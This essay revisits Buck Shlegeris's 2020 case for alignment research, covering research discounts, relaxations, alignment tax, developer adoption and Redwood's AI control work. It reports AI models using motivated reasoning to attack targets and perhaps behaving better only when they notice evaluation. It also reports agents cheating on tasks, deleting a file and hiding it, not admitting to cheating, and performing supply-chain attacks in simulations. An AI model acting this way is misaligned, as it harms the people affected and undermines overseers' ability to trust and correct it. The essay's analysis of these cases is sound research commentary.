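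It is also hard to tell what a failure means. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A developer who took the model's reasoning at face value would conclude that it had made an innocent mistake.

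Spotting the problem also did not lead to a quick fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both issues in its published accounts of earlier models. Newer models have behaved better in the recreated test, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models noticing that they are being evaluated. If the models are behaving better because they notice the evaluation, the problem is still there but harder to see.

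So AI doesn't closely resemble the spaceship without food. People respond to the failures, but they may find them late, misread them, or be unable to tell whether they have fixed them. That is a reason to have researchers working on alignment before the stakes are highest, though it is only weak evidence about whether one more person should join them.

Shlegeris told Khorton that he didn't know how big the field would have to be before extra effort was better spent elsewhere. He presumed that the value of another recruit falls gradually. He wrote that AI safety already had far more people than five years earlier, so anyone with a comparative advantage in some other way of improving the future should consider that option more strongly. Shah predicted on the podcast that people with no connection to effective altruism would come to work on alignment too. A government institute and a large AI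 company now work on it, which makes the field less neglected than it was in 2020.

### What a year now is worth

Shlegeris's second objection was that thinking ahead rarely works. He could name only one case in which people had prepared for a technical problem long before it arose. Cryptographers had begun to design encryption methods to withstand quantum computers, which could break the widely used RSA method. He suspected that they did it because they liked theoretical puzzles. A student added that the cryptographers had an easier task because they could define a quantum computer, while nobody knew what AGI would look like.

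Shlegeris proposed quantifying the difficulty by asking researchers how much safety research in the year AGI is built, or five years before, would be worth as much as one year of it now. He thought many researchers considered work in the year of AGI five or ten times as important, which makes a year of work now worth 10–20% of a year then. His 70% for this crux was also a kind of discount, so someone who accepts the five-to-tenfold rate could replace it with 10–20%, which would cut his overall 14% to between 2% and 4%.

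This discount is a better argument for delaying donations than for delaying research, because a donor can keep the money and fund research later, but a researcher can't save a year of work for later. adamShimi pointed out that breakthroughs usually build on decades of quieter research, so starting now might be the only way to have them in time.

Building the field early can also help. If the last five years before AGI matter most, the field needs trained people by then, and they may as well do the best safety research they can in the meantime. A student objected that a movement that starts too early could fizzle out and be harder to revive when it matters. Shlegeris took this seriously and said some people thought MIRI had already done this kind of damage by "being crazy on the internet", which had led respected machine learning researchers to dismiss the subject.

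### An infinitely fast computer

One of Shlegeris's two main arguments for starting early was that researchers can study relaxations, which are easier versions of a problem. As an example, he imagined being handed an infinitely fast computer on a USB drive and wanting to do good with it. He didn't know how to use it to make a drug for a particular disease. He wasn't even quite sure how to use it to make a million dollars on the stock market safely, though he thought he could probably work that out.

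This problem can't be harder than aligning a real AI system, because the infinitely fast computer can run any program that an ordinary one can. Any safe way to use machine learning would therefore also be a safe way to use this computer. Researchers who solve the easier problem may be able to apply part of the solution to the real one. If they fail, they at least learn early that they are in trouble.

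His other relaxation was a perfect function approximator, an idealised neural network that learns extremely well from any training data. He didn't think anyone knew how to use this safely either. But here he assumed away inner alignment, which means making sure that a trained system has the goals its developers trained it to have. That leaves outer alignment, or choosing the right goals. On the podcast in April, he said that inner alignment was half of the safety problem or more.

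A relaxed version of the problem can also be too easy. A student suggested treating AGI as a human and making it safe with the methods businesses use to run nuclear plants. Shlegeris rejected this because most humans aren't going to try to kill you. The assumption therefore removes the problem he wanted to study.

Even when the relaxation is a good one, the argument shows only that the easier problem has a solution if the real one does. People might still solve the real problem first, because researchers might learn to align neural networks by experimenting on them, and nobody can experiment on an infinitely fast computer. So nobody being able to solve the puzzle in 2020 was weak evidence that alignment would be very hard.

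### Security from the start

Most of Shlegeris's confidence in early work came from a comparison with computer security, which he said people at MIRI often emphasised. In this comparison, engineers are writing an operating system for a satellite that carries nuclear weapons and controls them by itself. The system will stay in space for 40 years, nobody will be able to change it, and it must have no security bugs. Some early decisions about how to write the software make it drastically easier or harder to prove that it is secure. The engineers therefore need to know how to build a secure system before they begin, because they can't easily add security at the end.

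Barnett disagreed, writing that safety engineering usually depends on small details of a system, which are hard to learn without the design in front of you. Relaxations leave out such details by design. He knew of no real system that people had made safe mainly through extensive abstract reasoning beforehand. Computer security came closest, but he thought that people could probably have developed the mathematics alongside the computers and that attackers don't usually get in through a conceptual mistake. He also doubted that anyone in 2010 could have given much useful advice on aligning the AI systems of 2020.

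Barnett's objection is strongest against work that tries to produce a finished safety method decades early. The engineers in the satellite example have a more modest goal, because they only need to learn which kinds of design they can later prove secure. But they already know what an operating system is and what a security bug looks like. Safety researchers in 2020 knew much less about AGI, so the example better supports starting safety work at the beginning of a project than decades before it.

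### The cryptographers' head start

Quantum-resistant cryptography, Shlegeris's only example of successful forethought, has since become a better test of both views. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised schemes such as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, although nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break the older methods. The head start also gave researchers time to discover that several rival proposals were insecure, including SIKE, which they broke in an hour on a laptop.

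In 2022, NIST asked for more digital signature schemes, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica helped design one candidate, HAWK, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, found a much faster attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

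HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK until Mythos did it. The attack cuts the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its appeal. The designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

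Starting early clearly helped here, since nobody had deployed HAWK and so no user had to change anything. The attack also counts against Barnett's claim about conceptual mistakes, because the flaw was in the mathematics. But Claude had previously found many vulnerabilities caused by programmers' errors in cryptographic software, as Barnett would expect.

The HAWK result also supports the view that late work is worth more. An AI system found in 60 hours what experts had missed in two years. If AI can do the same for alignment, a year of research close to AGI could be worth far more than ten years of research in 2020. But cryptographers can test an attack by running it to see whether it recovers the key. When they can't run it, checking is slow. Mythos took a week to find an attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident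 that it was correct. Alignment researchers have no equally clear test, so early work on how to check a proposed solution would keep its value even if AI later does most of the research.

### Experiments on trained models

Shlegeris thought safety methods should never rely on specific facts about how machine learning works, because those facts may stop being true as systems get smarter. He thought machine learning was still worth studying because its concrete examples can show theorists that their ideas are wrong. A student pointed out that the same argument rules out relying on any assumption that might later fail, and Shlegeris agreed. Applied strictly, this rule would leave researchers very few assumptions to work from.

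Much current alignment research instead tests training methods on existing models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' misbehaviour almost to zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training them on cases that closely resembled the test improved their scores on it but not their results in separate audits. Without trying both, nobody could have been sure that training the models to give advice would work better.

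The results also give Shlegeris's warning some support. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training often fails to carry over to new situations for the same model, developers have little reason to trust it in a much more capable one. But researchers discovered this weakness by experimenting on trained models, and they couldn't have run such experiments in 2020 on a hypothetical, infinitely fast computer.

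## Would AI developers use the solutions, and was his own research the right kind?

After Shlegeris argued for early research, a student pointed out that a safety method helps only if AI developers know it exists, find it worthwhile and decide to adopt it. Shlegeris gladly made this his fourth crux. He was fairly optimistic that developers would use such methods, because people at DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies trying to build AGI, had told him they wanted to align it so that it wouldn't kill everyone, and he believed them.

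### What alignment costs

The alignment tax is the extra cost or delay of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Shlegeris thought developers were more than 50% likely to use an alignment method that added only 10% to the cost, if they could understand in a day why it worked.

He was a lot more worried about a large tax. In his example, an unaligned system costs $10 billion, an aligned one costs $100 billion, and both prices halve every year. The aligned system costs $50 billion after one year, $25 billion after two and $12.5 billion after three. It reaches $10 billion after about 3.3 years, because halving a price 3.3 times divides it by ten. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore wait 3.3 years longer for the aligned system, and the wait is the same whatever the budget. It depends only on the ratio between the two prices:

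| Cost of the aligned system | Extra wait if prices halve every year |
|---|---|
| 10% more | 50 days |
| Twice as much | 1 year |
| Ten times as much | 3.3 years |

The unaligned system also gets cheaper during the wait. By the time the aligned one costs $10 billion, the unaligned one costs $1 billion, which many more organisations can afford. A rich enough developer could avoid the wait by paying $100 billion for the aligned system at the start, so the outcome depends on whether anyone does that before somebody else spends $10 billion on the unaligned one.

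Shlegeris thought a different kind of tax was more likely, and scarier. Building the aligned system might take three years longer. That is about the same delay as in his price example, but a developer may not be able to shorten it by spending more. Careful developers would then need a three-year lead over every careless one, and he didn't think they would have it.

Another student thought even the 10% case was too hopeful, because making an AGI safe would take a whole team, and developers who didn't care about safety would finish much sooner. When asked how bad that would be, Shlegeris said he didn't know, but guessed "pretty bad".

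### The problems developers are likely to ignore

A student objected that almost any software company will praise good security and then neglect it. Shlegeris agreed and said "that's how we might all die". He was optimistic about cases where alignment is cheap and easy to understand, and more doubtful about the rest. A few months later, he and Shah disagreed about how strongly companies' incentives would push them to pay for alignment.

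Nanda also found the security comparison very compelling, and he was especially concerned about subtle problems. Much of what MIRI worked on sounded weird to him. He wasn't sure whether to believe it, and he doubted that companies would invest heavily in solving it. Yet safety research seems most useful for subtle problems, since people would probably fix the obvious ones before deploying AGI even without the field of AI safety.

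This weakens the fourth crux more than it first appears to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of alignment problems are obvious and half subtle, and that developers would use a good solution to 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones. The average is 70%, which is Shlegeris's estimate. But if developers would have solved the obvious problems anyway, only the 45% matters to someone deciding whether to do safety research. Using 45% in his calculation lowers the 14% to 9%.

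Nanda added that he would be more confident if AGI were a single project costing something like $100 billion, which people would think about carefully, than if it were cheap and widespread. Shlegeris's account of falling prices implies that AGI would soon become cheap and widespread even if it began as such a project.

### Licences and billionaires

Even if every serious developer accepted the disadvantages of building AI safely, one person who wanted to cause havoc might not. Shlegeris said that in the long run, humanity must either stop people from wanting to kill everyone or stop them from being able to. The US government already arrests people who try to make smallpox. If a dangerous AI needed three TPU pods (large clusters of Google's AI chips), he expected governments to require a licence for the pods or run them all themselves, much as they control plutonium.

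But he didn't want to depend on this. He thought governments found it very hard to do complicated things correctly, and he would feel "pretty screwed" if safety required politicians to understand why and how to regulate AI chips.

Shlegeris was more relaxed about who would control an aligned AGI. If most American billionaires suddenly had enough money to rule the world, he thought there was at least a 70% chance that it would go really well, partly because they could ask their AGI what to do. A student answered that the richest 1% already ruled the country and weren't doing very good things, and that AGI in their hands would be scary. Shlegeris kept to his guess, but he did worry that better technology had led people to harm many more farm animals. He suspected this was a fluke and that people would stop if they were rich enough.

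In his closing summary, Shlegeris's fourth crux requires "goodish people" to use the solutions, so the 70% he gives it has to cover both whether the solutions are used and what kind of people use them. If control by a billionaire goes well exactly 70% of the time, the crux can reach 70% only if adoption is certain. Shlegeris did say "at least" 70%, and in a note to the transcript he hoped for something better than a randomly selected billionaire. Still, his figures leave little room for developers who ignore safety.

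He has since moved closer to the student's view. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, he says that a harmful concentration of power among humans may matter as much as an AI takeover for how well the future goes. He used to feel that the future would be very good if AI didn't kill everyone, but he no longer expects that.

### What developers did in 2026

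Cheating is a good first test of whether developers fix alignment problems, because customers dislike it and can often see it. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

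The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If every developer quickly adopted whatever works, the gap between developers should be smaller. But a company's attitude to safety can't fully explain the gap, because Google's own models vary so much. Gray Swan gives 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. We also can't tell from the rates how much each developer spent. A developer with a high rate may have refused to pay for a known solution, or may not know how its rivals lowered theirs.

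A low rate of misbehaviour on one test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra misbehaved more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulated security tests. In July, AISI had tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

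Companies have also made promises to the White House. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and to hire an outside auditor to do the same, by the end of the month. The agreement is voluntary and carries no penalties for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

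This supports Shlegeris's view that developers will accept a small tax, at least when their main American rivals accept it too. A monitoring team and an auditor cost little compared with training a leading model. Nobody yet knows whether any of the six would hold back a model for a year because an auditor objected, a situation much closer to the one he feared.

### Ten people on the inside

Shlegeris has come to plan for developers who will accept very little alignment tax. For several years after 2020, he gave talks on how he would align powerful AI if he had to do it immediately. He assumed a company that would accept some alignment tax and go somewhat slower than it could. In one version, the company feels it has to deploy its AI because it expects less careful rivals to cause a catastrophe if it holds back. Shlegeris later put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% if companies followed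 that sort of plan within the next ten years. He called this totally unacceptable and regretted having sounded so relaxed about it. He was growing more hopeful that companies could become more careful, but still thought they would probably do something riskier than his plan.

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) considers a company that talks about AI risk but has only ten employees who take misalignment seriously. He found it quite plausible that the leading company would be this irresponsible, and very likely that some companies would be if many had powerful AI at once.

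He imagined that the ten would have about 3% of the company's computing power. Their safety measures would have to be inexpensive and cause their colleagues almost no extra work, so that the company would find it easier to tolerate the ten than to fire them. He thought they could still reduce the risk substantially, especially if researchers elsewhere prepared inexpensive methods for them. In 2020, his example of a small tax was 10% of the cost of building an AGI. The two percentages measure different things, but by 2025 he was clearly designing for a smaller budget.

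Shah thought even this was too generous. He guessed that the ten would get about 0.3% of the computing power, and said that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work. Another commenter feared that companies would decide that people who worry about misalignment constantly cause trouble, and would stop hiring them.

Safety staff also leave voluntarily. In the discussion beneath *Ten people on the inside*, one commenter counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left the company. Others disagreed about how many had left because of its safety policies. According to another reply, most people who left leading AI companies over a lack of caution did so because they found working there very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. A company that loses the staff who look for subtle problems is less likely to fix those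 problems.

The 70% in Shlegeris's calculation doesn't reflect the number of developers, which also matters. If each of six companies independently had a 70% chance of using a good alignment method, the chance that all six would use it would be only about 12%. Real companies copy one another and face the same laws, so their choices aren't independent. But if a single unaligned system could cause a catastrophe, the least careful company matters more than the average one.

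### Two to one

Shlegeris could say almost nothing in the talk about his fifth crux, that his own research was the right kind, because MIRI didn't disclose that research. He wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a November 2019 question-and-answer session, that he spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach. He spent the other half on technical work, mostly working out mathematics for the undisclosed research and writing software based on it.

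Shlegeris could have worked for either MIRI or Christiano. He was good at what MIRI wanted, functional programming and type theory (two fairly mathematical approaches to writing software), but not at machine learning, which Christiano wanted. When he asked Christiano how much worse his work would be at MIRI, Christiano said four times worse. But Shlegeris thought that Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano were all much smarter than he was. Yudkowsky and Soares were at MIRI, so the count favored it "two to one", and he went there. He admitted that this didn't make him sound very virtuous.

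The count alone doesn't justify the choice. Suppose he gave MIRI's view two-thirds of the weight and Christiano's one-third, and that under each view the worse job is worth 1 unit. Christiano's job is then worth 4 units if Christiano is right and 1 if MIRI is, an average of 2. MIRI's job is worth 1 unit if Christiano is right, so its average is higher only if it is worth more than 2.5 units when MIRI is right. Shlegeris said he "crunched some numbers", but he didn't give them.

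Yudkowsky and Soares had also worked together for years and shared many assumptions, so the second man's opinion added much less evidence than the first's. Shlegeris had better reasons for trusting Soares in particular, because Soares's thinking had impressed him on the few subjects where he felt able to judge it, such as physics. By January 2020 Shlegeris had moved towards Christiano's view in many ways, but he stayed at MIRI because his skills suited it.

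### The programme that "largely failed"

MIRI had started the research in 2017. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explained that MIRI would keep the work private for the time being, partly in case the results helped others build AGI sooner. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the general aim, which was to find an entirely different basis for powerful AI, one that people could understand and align from the beginning. Developers train modern AI by gradient descent, adjusting a neural network in many small steps so that it makes fewer errors, and this can produce a very capable system whose workings nobody understands. MIRI's researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a functional programming language, and often thought about it in terms of type theory.

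In December 2019, a month before Shlegeris's talk, MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. One reason was that it was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, but he and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory.

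In the podcast, Shlegeris recalls that MIRI had more or less abandoned its main technical project, and that this was the project he had worked on.

The failure doesn't prove that he chose badly, since he had given his research only "maybe 50%" and a good bet can lose. Years later, a MIRI employee wrote that an ambitious research push, apparently this one, had been "absolutely the right bet" although essentially nothing came of it. Outsiders can't check this because MIRI never published the technical details. Soares's possible explanations also lead to different conclusions. The work may have been the right kind if the researchers carried out a good idea badly, but it wasn't if the theory was flawed.

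The programme also fits poorly with the fourth crux. Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to beat modern machine learning on efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. Developers who wanted to build on its new foundations might therefore have had to give up the methods that made their systems work, and the tax could have been far more than 10%. MIRI answered that it would mainly produce understanding, which it could pass on to whoever built AGI. That would burden developers less, but they would still have had to accept some unfamiliar ideas, and Nanda doubted that companies would invest much in those.

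### Redwood Research

In mid-2021, Shlegeris and several others dropped another project and began experiments on AI safety, work that became Redwood Research. By February 2025 he was its chief executive, according to the summary of his talk *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (2025).

Shlegeris is also critical of Redwood's early research. Its first project tried to stop a language model from continuing pieces of fan fiction with descriptions of injuries. He now says that the project went surprisingly badly and had little influence, and that Redwood should have begun with a one-month project. Redwood then tried to work out what happens inside neural networks, and he thinks it basically shouldn't have. He is happier with a three-week machine learning course that Redwood ran in December 2021 for about 40 people, most of whom were already interested in AI safety. Many of them,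 perhaps most, now work in the field, though he accepts that many would have done so anyway.

Redwood now works largely on limiting the harm that AI models could do if they were misaligned. Shlegeris says it looks for work that is fairly easy to do but might not otherwise get done, which suits developers who will accept only a small extra burden for safety. Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now attempts too little ambitious research.
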